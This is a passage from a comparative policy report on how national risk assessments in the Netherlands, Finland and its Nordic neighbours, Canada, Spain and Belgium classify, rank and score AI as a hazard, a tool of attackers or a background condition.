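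Social polarisation is a precedent for scoring a threat that also worsens others. It did not have its own category in the Dutch assessments before 2022. The network then decided to make it a separate category and also discuss it under other threats, to better reflect the effects of social tension. One of the resulting scenarios, polarisation over conspiracy theories, is now rated "serious" and "likely". The network could treat AI the same way.

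The case for a separate AI scenario is strongest for accidents. Deliberate misuse of AI usually fits an existing category, such as terrorism, espionage or cybercrime, but an unintended failure may not. The network's method can score such failures because it covers accidents as well as attacks. One of its existing cyber scenarios is a configuration error at a major internet provider, which the experts rated "substantial" and "likely". In a comparable AI scenario, a grid operator's software might misjudge demand on a cold evening and disconnect several regions. The existing blackout scenarios would cover most of the consequences, but experts would have to consider a new cause, and they might find that operators could no longer run the grid by hand.

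The services liken the arrival of AI to that of electricity, which also became part of almost every product and service. The Dutch assessment has two scenarios for the loss of electricity, one of them among the most serious in the matrix. It has none for the misuse of electricity, which would make little sense. If AI becomes as essential as the services expect, the natural counterpart would be a scenario in which a widely used AI system fails or a foreign supplier withdraws it.

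Experts would have little past experience for estimating the likelihood of a separate AI scenario, and a score could suggest more certainty than they have. The network already has this problem with cyberattacks, whose knock-on effects it describes as extremely difficult to predict, but it still scores them. It would be sensible to keep deliberate misuse of AI under the existing threats, include AI explicitly in those scenarios, and add one scenario for an unintended AI failure.

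### The government's position since then

The Dutch government (2025) took the amplifier view in its 12 December 2025 reply to the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which had advised it on AI, power and democratic values in foreign policy. The government cited the services' finding that AI will probably strengthen nearly all existing threats as evidence that AI carries significant risks as well as opportunities.

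The council's first four recommendations concern European regulation, European AI capacity, a consistent Dutch policy and leadership in international bodies. In these four, the council does not ask for an AI scenario in the national risk assessment, and the government does not offer one in its answers to the first three. The omission is unsurprising in an exchange about foreign policy, so it is weak evidence that anyone considered and rejected the idea.

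Some of the measures address risks that the services identified. Several ministries are analysing the country's risky strategic dependencies, including those in digital supply chains, though the Dutch government says little about the results because they are sensitive. It is also considering joining a European programme of very large AI computing centres, which is meant to reduce reliance on suppliers outside Europe. These measures could limit the damage if a foreign supplier withdrew its AI, but they would not help much if a European system failed by accident.

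Responsibility for AI remains divided among ministries, and the government relies on working groups to bring them together. It is also developing an international AI strategy and an AI competence centre. The ministers of foreign affairs and economic affairs signed the reply with the state secretary for the interior. The Ministry of Justice and Security, which asked the network to start preparing national risk assessments, did not sign it.

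## AI inside preparedness scenarios: Finland and its neighbours

Finland's latest national risk assessment lists 24 risks, and AI does not appear to be one of them. Officials instead mention AI as a change in the country's circumstances and as a tool for attackers. A major reason is that planners use the assessment to keep society running in a crisis, so many entries describe what would stop working, such as the power supply or the payment system, without specifying the cause.

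### How the Finnish assessment works

Finland's Ministry of the Interior has commissioned national risk assessments since 2015. The *National risk assessment 2023* includes an event only if it is sudden and serious and has a wide national impact on the "vital functions of society", which the state aims to maintain in all circumstances. These include government, defence and energy supply. The assessment is the starting point for preparedness under the Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025), the current policy for protecting these functions. It also fulfils Finland's reporting duty to the EU.

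The ministry does not draw up the list alone. Each branch of government chooses the threats and disruptions in its own field that could affect the whole country, and the ministry combines them. Officials then describe every risk in the same verbal form. In an earlier edition, Sisäministeriö set out four elements:

- the threat or threats behind the event
- the target
- the way the event would come about
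- the way faults and disruptions would spread and multiply

Officials also judged whether each event was becoming more or less likely, and whether it would affect the vital functions directly or indirectly. The trend shows only the direction of change, so two risks could both be "increasing" even if one was a hundred times more probable than the other.

AI can have three roles in a scenario description. It can be the event itself, for example if an AI system that several hospitals use gives wrong doses. It can be a tool, for example if a hostile state uses it to find weaknesses in the electricity grid. Or it can be a background condition, such as a general reliance on AI that makes many other events worse. The Finnish form has an obvious place for AI as a tool, in the part on how the event would come about. But AI would then be only one phrase in an entry about a power cut.

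The 2023 edition covered 21 threat scenarios and disruptions, including information influence (attempts to manipulate what people believe), the use of military force, disruptions in energy supply and threats to health security, according to *Finland’s national risk assessment maps out potential risks and supports preparedness* (2023), a summary by the National Emergency Supply Agency (Huoltovarmuuskeskus). Most of the risks were the same as in 2018, but the account of Finland's circumstances had changed, above all because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The agency also lists climate change, digitalisation, hybrid influence and networked production chains as important trends, but not AI. The assessment came out less than three months after ChatGPT was released. A summary this short could have left out a passing mention of AI, but it is fair evidence that officials did not consider AI a major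 development.

Huoltovarmuuskeskus cautions that the list is not exhaustive and that every organisation should analyse the risks to its own work in more detail. A power company, for example, could not treat the 2023 edition as a reason to ignore AI. Regional assessments supplement the national one.

### The 2026 edition

The ministry published a new edition on 2 November 2026. *МВС Фінляндії оприлюднило оновлений список загроз для країни* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Європейська правда, relays the main points from Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster.

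| | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 21 | 24 |
| Main additions | Few, as most risks were the same as in 2018 | Disrupted access to information; a shortage of skilled workers in a crisis; effects of disruptions on global supply chains and production |
| Changes in Finland's circumstances | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, climate change, digitalisation, hybrid influence, networked production | Great-power rivalry, long-term problems with Russia, the growing importance of the Arctic, rapid technological change including AI |

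The three additions account for the full rise from 21 to 24 entries, so AI has no entry of its own unless officials also replaced or renamed an older one. But AI has become more prominent as a background condition. Matti Sarasmaa, the ministry's most senior civil servant, named rapid technological change, including the development of AI, as one of the key drivers of change.

The updated assessment also treats AI as a tool, linking it to wide-ranging threats such as an increase in cyberattacks, according to Suomenmaa's *Kansallinen riskiarvio tuo esiin datakeskuksiin liittyvän terroriuhan* (2026). On the day of publication, Veli-Pekka Kivimäki of the Finnish Security and Intelligence Service (Supo) said that AI makes it possible to do more in cyber operations and to do it faster. He described a race between attackers and defenders that is speeding up. Supo regards Russian cyberattacks on Finland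 as continuous, so it can assess AI by its effect on attacks that are already happening.

Suomenmaa also reports that the assessment includes a terrorist threat to data centres, which house the computers behind online services and most AI. New Zealand's technology entry does not mention this danger to AI's physical equipment. Four weeks later, a working group on AI and foreign policy advised the foreign minister to prepare 50 sites that data centre projects could lease, according to Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026). The group wanted to shorten the permit process and reduce environmental harm. More data centres might make Finland less dependent on computers abroad, but would also give the authorities more buildings to protect.

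Finland's new entry on access to information may matter more for AI than any mention of AI by name. It covers situations in which the authorities, organisations or ordinary people cannot get the information they need, or get unreliable or outdated information, when they need it most. The definition does not require an attacker, so it could cover AI accidents as well as misuse. For example, it would apply if an emergency service relied on an AI system to summarise incoming reports and the system left out a flooded road. It would also apply if somebody used AI to make a fake evacuation notice. By contrast, nearly all the examples in New Zealand's technology entry concern misuse.

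The 2026 edition also rates the likelihood of information influence as high, according to Kokoomuksen eduskuntaryhmä's *Kokoomuksen Limnell* (2026), a statement from the parliamentary group of the National Coalition Party. As with the Dutch influence scenario, the rating does not isolate AI's contribution. The statement's warnings about AI come from Jarno Limnell, a member of parliament who specialises in cyber security, not from the assessment. He argues that AI makes influence campaigns harder to recognise, and that a fake video of an official or a false instruction in a crisis could spread quickly and do real damage. He mainly objects that nobody clearly leads Finland's response, and he wants the government to choose a responsible body and secure funding for the National Emergency Supply Agency's analysis of the information environment.

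### What officials fear most

The most dangerous crises for Finland are those that accumulate and trigger others, according to Demokraatti's *Riskiarvio* (2026), a news analysis of the new edition. Its main example is a long and widespread power cut after a cyberattack or physical sabotage of the grid. Payments and telecommunications would fail, then transport and the water supply would begin to falter. The public mood would worsen quickly, adding to the disorder. Each new shock does more damage when there is less time to recover from the previous one.

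AI could make this sequence worse even if it caused none of the individual failures. An attacker who uses AI to prepare attacks faster could strike again before repair crews have finished. Defenders might also use AI to locate faults or restore computer systems sooner. The assessment's emphasis on recovery time suggests that planners should measure how quickly attacks can follow one another against how quickly the country can recover.

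Demokraatti reports that the hardest threat to repel is prolonged hybrid influence combined with broad political pressure, because it has no clear beginning and is difficult to define. Border controls and armed forces do little against it. The pressure could come from countries Finland had considered allies as well as from familiar opponents, and they could use technological dependence for extortion. A foreign supplier's control over an important AI service could be used this way, although Demokraatti does not mention AI in this context. A military attack would cause the worst physical and human destruction, but Finland has straightforward, well-practised ways to respond.

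The assessment is a planning tool, not a forecast. It gives no date or likely culprit for the major power cut and proposes no measures. Each branch of government has to decide for itself how to prepare.

### The critical infrastructure assessment

A separate Finnish assessment covers critical infrastructure. Since 1 July 2025, a law based on the EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities (organisations whose services society cannot easily do without) has required the government to approve one. Sisäministeriö's *Kansallinen riskiarvio 2026* (2025), the decision that launched the work, set 17 January 2026 as the deadline. The same working group was to complete this assessment first and then use its public parts in the general edition, which implies that the government keeps other parts confidential.

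The law requires officials to cover specified types of risk, including natural hazards, accidents, public health threats, terrorism, hybrid threats, the activities of foreign states, technology-related threats to national security and the misuse of location data. It does not list AI. The technology category could include AI, but its focus on national security encourages officials to consider AI as a tool used in security threats.

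Two other requirements leave more room for AI as an event. Officials must consider how sectors depend on one another, including across borders, which would clearly cover the failure of an AI service that several sectors share. They must also consider incidents that organisations report under the law, so an AI failure that disrupted a hospital could influence the assessment even if nobody had foreseen it. But ministries had until 17 July 2026 to name the critical entities in their sectors, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Yhteiskunnan häiriönsietokyvyn kannalta kriittisten toimijoiden määrittäminen valmistumassa* (2026), a government announcement. That was six months after the deadline for the assessment, so the first version can have drawn on few such reports, if any.

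### The security service's overview

Supo's yearly overview of national security, presented on 10 March 2026, treats AI mainly as a tool of unfriendly states, according to Demokraatti's *Supo* (2026). Language models have made it much easier to run influence campaigns in small languages such as Finnish. A foreign campaign once needed people who wrote Finnish well, and clumsy grammar could give it away. Finland has thus lost some of the protection its language used to provide, as the Netherlands has with phishing emails in Dutch.

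Supo also raises the possibility that people who understand AI poorly could become more radical through conversations with a language model, without any involvement by a hostile state. The Dutch services doubted that more extremist propaganda leads more people to radicalise, but Supo is concerned about chatbots, which, unlike propaganda, reply to one person's grievances and can continue for weeks. Supo treats AI as a background condition that could worsen an existing threat, since the danger would still be the violence that might follow.

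Supo also worries about dependence on foreign cloud services. It thinks that moving the state's most critical information to them could weaken Finland's control over its own affairs, and it wants fully Finnish alternatives for critical systems. Supo rates the terrorist threat at level three on a five-step scale, but it has no comparable scale for AI.

### Four cybersecurity futures

Finnish officials have considered AI in most depth in a foresight report, Traficom's *Cybersecurity scenarios 2035* (2026). Traficom is the transport and communications agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. More than 200 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society took part between autumn 2024 and spring 2026. They identified 18 drivers of change, including the development of AI and machine learning. Traficom then built four scenarios from different combinations of the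 eight drivers with the greatest impact.

Unlike a risk assessment scenario, each of these describes a whole world in 2035 and not a single emergency. The agency gives no likelihoods and expects the real 2035 to resemble a mixture. The four worlds are:

- **Torchbearer**, with strict EU regulation and a moderate pace of new technology
- **Fragmentation**, in which people no longer share a common base of information
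- **Two Realms**, with severe conflict between great powers and little global trade in technology
- **Data Empires**, with powerful technology companies, weak regulation and rapid adoption of new technology

AI is a background condition in all four scenarios, because Traficom describes AI development as one layer of each. In the Torchbearer scenario, for example, the makers of large language models fail to fix the models' errors or make them profitable. Investors withdraw, and the collapse causes a financial crisis in the United States. European companies turn to smaller models that they train on carefully checked data. In the EU, AI agents manage everyday chores on users' behalf, but they have limited access rights and a human can always overrule them.

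Traficom's experts describe a scenario in which a slump in AI could help attackers. Companies have built too much computing capacity, so processors and graphics cards become cheap, and attackers buy them to make better deepfakes. Regulators restrict what AI assistants can do because those that know a user's verified identity hold a risky combination of biometric and personal data.

The hypothetical financial crisis is the closest any of these Finnish documents comes to treating AI as an event. It would start in the AI industry, without an attacker or a malfunction in Finland. According to Demokraatti's account of the 2026 risk assessment, Finland is especially vulnerable to international financial crises because its public finances are weak. A collapse in AI investment could therefore harm Finland through its economy, a risk that planners would miss if they thought of AI only as a cyber threat.

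Traficom wants the scenarios to support a cyber threat assessment under the national cybersecurity strategy, and it suggests that organisations use them in training and planning. They are more useful for testing a plan than for ranking risks, because they do not indicate which of the four worlds to expect. A hospital, for example, could use them to check whether its backup arrangements would still work in each one.

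### The threat in practice

Traficom's reports on current events describe AI as a tool. Its *Cybersecurity in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports that Finland's cyber situation stayed stable, but that the use of AI in attacks had become a key concern, along with break-ins to Microsoft 365 accounts and weaknesses at suppliers. By December Traficom was warning that autonomous tools speed up attacks and leave defenders less time to respond, according to The New Finland's *AI-driven data breaches detected in Finland* (2026). This warning came a month after the new risk assessment, and on the usual three-year cycle the next assessment is not due until 2029. Until then, Finland has to rely on its security agencies for up-to-date information on the risks.

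Less attention goes to the risks that organisations create by using AI themselves. Traficom's *Tekoälyn käyttö kriittisillä sektoreilla* (2026) reports the results of the agency's spring 2026 survey of organisations critical to Finland's security of supply. Of the respondents, 90% used AI, but only 41% had carried out threat modelling (working out how somebody could attack their systems), and only 28% thought they knew enough about the cyber security of AI. Most (80%) had a policy on the use of AI, while 17% had no policy, strategy or system of oversight.

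Traficom calls these results indicative, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap between use and preparation is large among the organisations that carry out the vital functions. Even this survey approaches AI through cyber security. An organisation that has modelled attacks on its AI system may still not know what to do if the system gives bad advice without being attacked.

### Estonia, Norway and Sweden

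Estonia's national assessment has more places where AI could appear than Finland's fixed form. The Estonian Government Office opens it with a section on the general environment and emerging risks, based on opinion surveys, strategy papers and other public sources. This section covers trends in areas such as cyberspace, the economy, public health and social cohesion. The section could include AI as a background condition without any agency having to claim it as a hazard. The published method does not mention AI by name.

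Estonia also analyses ten sectors, including energy, health, banking, digital infrastructure and central government. The list comes from the same EU directive as Finland's critical infrastructure assessment. Authorities in each sector take every risk in the national assessment and study its most probable worst-case impact on essential services. The sector analyses therefore cover severe harm, whereas the national hazard analysis uses the most likely crisis. Because they start from risks that officials have already identified, they would include an AI failure only if it were on the national list.

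Norway's intelligence and security services issue three public assessments in the first quarter of every year. One is the National Security Authority (NSM)'s *Risiko 2026* (2026), and the other two come from the Intelligence Service and the Police Security Service. A yearly publication can keep up with AI better than a three-year one. But NSM's main task is to protect Norway against espionage, sabotage, terrorism and hybrid threats, so its reports are better suited to covering AI as an attacker's tool than as a source of accidents.

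Sweden has had an agency for psychological defence since 2022, and Limnell holds it up as an example for Finland. He does not think Finland needs to copy it, but he wants it to be equally clear who leads when a large influence campaign begins. Someone would then be responsible for handling an AI-made campaign even if AI never appeared on a risk list.

### How the focus on vital functions affects AI

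Planning around vital functions is useful when a technology changes quickly. Officials in 2023 knew that hospitals would need electricity in 2026, even though they could not have predicted which AI tools attackers would use by then. The Dutch analysts argue that a power failure has largely the same impact whatever its cause. Finland's plans are therefore less likely to become outdated than a detailed AI scenario, which might describe a system no longer in use three years later.

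The weakness is that the cause of a crisis can affect how it develops. A storm damages power lines in one area and then passes. An AI-assisted attacker can observe the repairs, change methods and strike elsewhere, and a faulty AI system can repeat the same mistake in every organisation that uses it until somebody notices. The same vital function fails in each case, but engineers would need different information to restore it and would face different risks in switching systems back on.

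Finnish agencies' focus on hostile states further narrows their view of AI. This focus is understandable in a country that shares a long border with Russia, and it led the agencies to notice early how AI affects influence campaigns and cyberattacks. But it also means that their documents usually discuss AI in connection with someone who intends harm. The new entry on access to information partly corrects this, because it starts from missing or false information rather than an enemy.

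AI could eventually enter the assessment by becoming a vital service, as the Dutch services' comparison with electricity suggests. Most of the critical organisations that responded to Traficom's survey already use AI, but the survey does not show whether they could operate for a week without it. If many could not, the sudden loss of a major AI service would meet Finland's existing test for a national risk.

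## AI ranked by expert survey: Canada, Spain and Belgium

Canada's foresight unit ranked AI sixth out of 35 possible disruptions. The rank comes from a survey in which respondents scored short descriptions, whereas Dutch and Swiss experts score detailed scenarios. Spain surveys experts every year, but AI is not one of the risks they score. Belgium names AI as a risk in its national assessment but does not score it.

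### Canada's National Risk Profile

Canada's official risk assessment, the National Risk Profile, has so far dealt only with natural hazards. Public Safety Canada, the federal department responsible for emergency management, published the first edition in 2023. It covered earthquakes, wildfires and floods, the three costliest hazards facing Canadians according to PreventionWeb's summary of that edition, *National Risk Profile*. The second round of research covers heat events, hurricanes and space weather, and officials were planning a third, according to the department's *Backgrounder* on the profile's future.

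Choosing hazards by cost works against AI. Governments and insurers can add up several decades of flood losses, but they have no comparable record for AI. A serious hazard could be left out because it is new.

The profile's federal "all-hazards" method would allow a wider scope. Government defence scientists had expanded it from single departments to the whole country (Government of Canada, 2023). Public Safety Canada's *All Hazards Risk Assessment Methodology Guidelines 2011-2012* already mentioned man-made threats alongside natural and health hazards. Officials also intend to add hazards that people cause, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, according to HSToday's *Canada's First National Risk Profile Examines Earthquakes, Wildfires and Floods*. AI could then enter the profile as a tool for cyberattacks. This may take a while, since each of the first two rounds covers only three hazards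 and the library record for Public Safety Canada's *National risk profile* (2023) lists the series as biennial.

The profile also assesses how well Canada could cope. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* compares risk assessment to noticing a deer on the road, and capability assessment to knowing how to steer and brake. For AI, capability assessment would include finding out whether hospitals could keep working if an AI system failed.

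### AI in Canada's foresight ranking

The ranking that includes AI is in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), a report by Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight centre. Policy Horizons published it in April 2024 to help decision-makers choose which disruptions to anticipate first, according to Futuribles (2024), a French foresight organisation.

Staff compiled a list of 35 disruptions from published literature, interviews and workshops. They then surveyed around 500 "stakeholders, colleagues, and foresight experts" inside and outside the government. Respondents scored each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and estimated when it could occur, on a scale from one year to ten or more. The ten disruptions with the highest combined scores were:

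| Overall place | Disruption | Place on likelihood | Place on impact | Expected in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 8 | 3 years |
| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 2 | 2 | 7 years |
| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 7 | 5 | 6 years |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 9 | 7 | 4 years |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 | Outside top 10 | 5 years |
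| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 10 | Outside top 10 | 6 years |
| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | Outside top 10 | 10 | 8 years |
| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 6 | Outside top 10 | 5 years |
| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | Outside top 10 | 3 | 6 years |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | Outside top 10 | 9 | 6 years |

AI ranked sixth overall even though it was tenth on likelihood and outside the top ten on impact. The combined score favours disruptions that score fairly high on both measures. World war had the highest impact of the 35 disruptions but did not make the overall top ten, because respondents thought it less likely.

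The definition of "Artificial intelligence runs wild" is much milder than its title, which suggests machines that nobody can control. In the definition, AI develops quickly and people use it everywhere, society cannot keep up, and few people understand where and how others are using it. The definition does not require an AI system to malfunction or act against its operators. The wide use of AI in Finland's critical organisations suggests that part of the definition may already be true.

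Policy Horizons Canada describes more serious consequences in its discussion of the item. Competition could lead developers to cut corners, and AI could threaten access to essential services by exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AI-generated content could divide the population, biased training data could worsen inequality, and AI's energy and water use could strain supplies. But the survey list contains only the short definition, so the rank is not a judgement on any one of these dangers.

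AI is also part of the top-ranked disruption, defined as an information ecosystem so full of content from people and AI that it is almost impossible to know what is real. Respondents expected this within three years, half the time they gave for AI running wild. Attackers could also use AI for cyberattacks, which ranked fourth. AI's sixth place therefore understates its role in the higher-ranked disruptions, but the survey doesn't show how much AI contributed to respondents' scores for those two.

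Policy Horizons Canada also studied how the disruptions might affect one another. For each of seven preselected disruptions, respondents chose two others that it would make more likely. AI running wild was one of six closely linked disruptions, which the unit says could reinforce one another in a "perfect storm". The survey does not establish this, because respondents had to name two links even if they thought there were none, and the unit itself cautions that the links do not imply cause and effect.

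### What sixth place requires of the Canadian government

As with any foresight report, a high ranking does not oblige any department to take responsibility for AI, prepare a plan or explain why it has not done so. Policy Horizons Canada says the disruptions are plausible but "neither a forecast nor a commentary on current policies", and that the report does not necessarily represent the government's views. The unit offers questions for officials to ask themselves, such as whether a disruption falls within their responsibilities and whether their current policies would still work if it happened.

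Policy Horizons Canada continued to study AI after the 2024 ranking. Its *Foresight on AI* (2025) sets out ten insights for policymakers and examines which assumptions about AI they should challenge before basing decisions on them. The unit's *Foresight on AI* (2026) explores AI's possible capabilities and longer-term risks in four scenarios, again presented as tools, not predictions. Both publications cover AI in more detail than the 2024 ranking, but they are a different kind of study and do not update its scores.

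The two Canadian documents are compatible because they serve different purposes. The National Risk Profile covers how likely and how damaging an emergency would be, and whether the country could respond. The foresight ranking covers changes that officials should think about, including gradual ones. "AI runs wild" has no start date or location, so an emergency manager could not plan an evacuation or repair operation for it. Officials could agree with the survey respondents about AI and still have good reason to leave it out of the profile.

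The documents are broadly consistent where their subjects overlap. In the third-ranked disruption, constant fires, floods and storms overwhelm the emergency services, and fires and floods are two of the profile's first three hazards. The documents are less consistent on cyberattacks, which respondents ranked fourth but neither of the profile's first two rounds includes. Cyberattacks could clearly cause a national emergency, and Public Safety Canada intends to include them. Their omission matters more for AI policy than the absence of "AI runs wild", because AI could make such an emergency worse within a few years.

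### Spain's annual survey

Spain's National Security Department (Departamento de Seguridad Nacional), part of the prime minister's office, writes a yearly national security report for parliament. The report has included a survey of experts since 2019. For the latest edition, *Informe Anual de Seguridad Nacional 2025* (2026), the department surveyed 806 people in February and March 2026. The National Security Council approved the report on 21 April, and the government released it on 13 May, according to *Spain names Russia as top threat while China ties deepen* (Williamson, 2026).

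Respondents score the impact and likelihood of 16 risks from 0 to 5. The list comes from the 2021 National Security Strategy, which predates ChatGPT. AI is not on the list, so respondents cannot score it even if they consider it a serious risk.

The previous edition, the Departamento de Seguridad Nacional's *Informe Anual de Seguridad Nacional 2024* (2025), contains the full scores of 408 respondents. The department multiplied the average impact by the average likelihood to get a "risk intensity" between 0 and 25. Six of the 16 risks show how this works:

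| Place | Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vulnerability of cyberspace | 4.04 | 4.05 | 16.39 |
| 2 | Disinformation campaigns | 3.70 | 4.12 | 15.23 |
| 3 | Irregular migration | 3.57 | 3.85 | 13.75 |
| 9 | Energy vulnerability | 3.67 | 3.21 | 11.76 |
| 10 | Threats to critical infrastructure | 3.89 | 2.94 | 11.42 |
| 16 | Proliferation of weapons of mass destruction | 3.58 | 2.37 | 8.47 |

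Cyberspace and disinformation again ranked highest in the 2025 edition. Respondents rated both above 4 for impact and close to 4 for likelihood, and expected them to worsen most over the next five years.

AI appears in the Spanish reports mainly as an amplifier of these two leading risks and of crime. In the 2024 edition, officials wrote that new technologies, especially AI, made other threats easier to carry out, and they pointed to a growing number of AI tools for creating false content. A year later, the Departamento de Seguridad Nacional wrote that AI now supported whole disinformation campaigns, from strategy to day-to-day operations, rather than only the production of content. Officials therefore became more concerned about AI between the two editions, but they expressed this only in words. The higher impact score for disinformation might partly reflect the same concern, though the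 survey did not ask respondents for their reasons.

The survey comes closest to AI in its questions about the next ten years. Respondents choose an optimistic, central or pessimistic future for each of four areas (geopolitics, the economy and society, technology, and the environment). In the 2024 edition, more than half chose the pessimistic future for technology. The accompanying text says that technologies such as semiconductors and generative AI pose serious security challenges, and that states and others could use advanced technology to gain influence. It doesn't mention accidents, and it groups AI with semiconductors, so the answers show unease about technology in general rather than a view on AI.

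AI could still be added to the list. In April 2025, the National Security Council approved a revision of the 2021 strategy because the geopolitical situation had changed so much. The experts who answer the survey can't add AI themselves, but if the strategy's drafters name it as a risk, the experts could score it the following year.

### Belgium's emerging risks

Belgium's National Crisis Centre names eleven "emerging risks" in its risk analysis for 2023–2026 but scores almost none of them. The technological ones include AI, 5G and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with an internet connection), according to The Brussels Times' *Cyberattacks, fake news and climate change*. Other emerging risks include social polarisation and the erosion of privacy.

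The whole analysis covers 118 risks and took 160 experts from 140 organisations two years to complete. The experts rated the likelihood of most risks and their impact on people, society, the environment and finances. The centre identified 29 as key risks. Threats from hostile actors dominate the results, with disinformation, espionage and cyberattacks among the main concerns.

The National Crisis Centre says it treats emerging risks differently because they do not yet pose a real danger to society, although they could affect every other risk for better or worse. There is also too little historical data and knowledge for numerical estimates, so experts describe the effects in words. Belgium treats AI as an amplifier of other risks but gives it its own entry. This makes AI easier to find than in the Dutch assessment, but no easier to compare with a flood or a power cut.

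The emerging risks are new in this edition. For the previous one, covering 2018–2023, 100 experts from 40 public bodies assessed only natural, technical and economic, health and man-made risks, according to the National Crisis Centre's *Belgian National Risk Assessment*. By adding emerging risks, the centre has made AI more visible. It also consulted many more organisations. The centre concluded that the overall level of risk had risen over the three years, ITdaily reported, but no separate score for AI can have contributed to that rise.

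Climate change is an emerging risk too, and the centre estimated its effects in numbers. Experts agreed on one climate scenario, kept the description of each hazard the same, and estimated how much more or less likely each hazard would be in 2050–2053. They expected dike failures and invasive species to be among the risks that would increase most. They expected heatwaves to become only slightly more likely, because they are already very likely.

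The same technique could work for AI. Experts could start with the existing scenario of a cyberattack on a government body, in which malicious software infects 20–50% of computers, and estimate how much more likely it would become if attackers had better AI. But they would first have to agree on how AI will develop, which is much harder than choosing a climate scenario because there is less research. Holding the scenario constant would also miss attacks that AI makes larger. The 2018–2023 edition is a better model because experts estimated how climate change would affect both likelihood and impact.

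An AI accident would still be hard to classify. Belgium's National Crisis Centre defines its cyber risks as malicious attacks, so a faulty AI system that gave hospitals wrong advice would not count as one. The centre will also need to revisit its view that emerging risks pose no real danger yet in the next edition, since the current analysis runs only to 2026.

### How wording changes a risk's place

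The people who choose which risks to list influence AI's rank more than the people who score them. AI is sixth in Canada because Policy Horizons listed it, and it has no rank in Spain because the 2021 strategy did not list it. AI might have come first in Canada if Policy Horizons had combined AI-generated falsehoods, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the spread of AI into one item. If it had instead divided AI into job losses, biased decisions and system failures, each might have fallen outside the top ten.

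The results for cyberattacks show how much an item's wording matters. Canadian respondents placed cyberattacks among the ten most likely disruptions, but their survey described regular attacks that interrupt services such as electricity and the internet. Belgian experts considered an attack on critical infrastructure unlikely, but their scenario had computer systems out of action for more than a week, so both groups could be right. Wording would matter just as much for an item about AI, since most people would consider "a hospital's AI system makes a serious mistake" more likely and less damaging than "AI systems fail in hospitals across the country".

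Policy Horizons Canada notes that a disruption's effects can seem positive or negative depending on one's point of view, and its list includes an economic boom in the Arctic. Its impact score therefore measures how much a disruption would change, not only how much harm it would do. A respondent who expected AI to transform medicine for the better could reasonably have given it a 5.

### The effect of the formula

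Another problem with the Spanish scores is that likelihood largely determines the ranking. In the 2024 edition, average impact ranged only from 3.21 to 4.04, while average likelihood ranged from 2.37 to 4.12. Threats to critical infrastructure ranked second on impact but tenth overall, while irregular migration ranked eleventh on impact but third overall.

This would put any severe but improbable AI scenario at a disadvantage. If every respondent gave such a scenario the maximum impact of 5 and the average likelihood rating was 1.5, its intensity would be 7.5, below all 16 existing risks. The scale also stops at 5, so respondents could not rate one disaster as a thousand times worse than another. The Dutch scales rise in tenfold steps, so they capture such differences better.

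Averages also hide disagreement, which is common about AI. If half the respondents gave AI 5 for both impact and likelihood and the other half gave it 1 for both, each average would be 3 and the intensity would be 9, at the bottom of Spain's "medium" band. Multiplying each person's two scores first, then averaging the results, would give 13, which is "high". The order of calculation can therefore change the rating, and neither figure would show that respondents were split.

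Small differences in rank deserve little weight. In the 2024 edition, energy vulnerability would have ranked seventh instead of ninth if its average likelihood had been 0.2 points higher. The department printed its averages to as many as nine decimal places, which is more precision than a survey of opinions can support.

### Who answers, and what has just happened

Respondents tend to come from the fields that the list already covers. Spain's respondents belong to the bodies and working groups of the national security system, and the department sorts them into 15 areas of interest, such as cybersecurity, terrorism and migration, none of which is AI. Canada's panel included foresight experts and the unit's colleagues, who may be more inclined than emergency planners to take new technologies seriously. Policy Horizons did not publish separate results for AI specialists, so it's unclear whether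 specialists would have placed AI higher or lower.

Recent events also influence the answers. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain lost power, and in the next survey energy vulnerability rose from ninth place to third. Energy vulnerability had already come first in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Belgium's National Crisis Centre acknowledges that the country's 2021 floods undoubtedly affected how experts judged flood risk. A widely reported AI failure shortly before a survey could raise AI's place in the same way, even if the danger had hardly changed.

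The blackout is probably the main reason for the rise in Spain, but the number of respondents also almost doubled between the two surveys. The Departamento de Seguridad Nacional attributes that increase to the participation of scientists, who had joined a year earlier. The different mix of respondents could therefore explain some of the change. To separate the two effects, the department would have to compare the answers of people who took part in both years.

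### The effect of the time horizon

AI would probably rank higher over a longer time horizon. Canadian respondents expected AI to run wild in about six years, or around 2030, which is outside the period of Belgium's analysis and the five years covered by the Dutch assessment. Experts in all three countries could therefore have the same expectations about AI, but it would appear as a prominent risk only in the Canadian survey. Spain's survey is also consistent with an effect of time horizon, since AI appears by name only in the ten-year question.

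Other rankings also change with the time horizon. The *Informe Global de Riesgos 2026* (2026), a summary of the World Economic Forum's survey of more than 1,300 experts, separates the results into three periods to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities. Belga News Agency's *Belgium particularly vulnerable to geopolitical tensions and disinformation* reports that climate risks fell in the short-term ranking, while extreme weather and biodiversity loss led the long-term one. Depending on the period chosen, someone could accurately report that climate risks had become less prominent or that they were the greatest danger.

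The Canadian survey does not set a period for its likelihood score. Respondents judged separately how likely a disruption was and when it could occur, so one person may have taken "likely" to mean by 2030 and another to mean eventually. A clearer question would ask for the chance of a specific AI failure within five years and define how many people or services it would have to affect. Asking it in the same words every year would show whether concern was rising, as Spain's survey already does for cyberspace and disinformation.

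## Assessments the public cannot see in full: Australia and Singapore

The Australian government publishes several documents about national dangers, but none of them appears to compare AI with floods, pandemics and power cuts on one scale. There are three possible explanations for a missing result of this kind:

- officials assessed AI and kept the result secret
- officials assessed other risks but not AI
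- the government has no assessment that compares risks of different kinds

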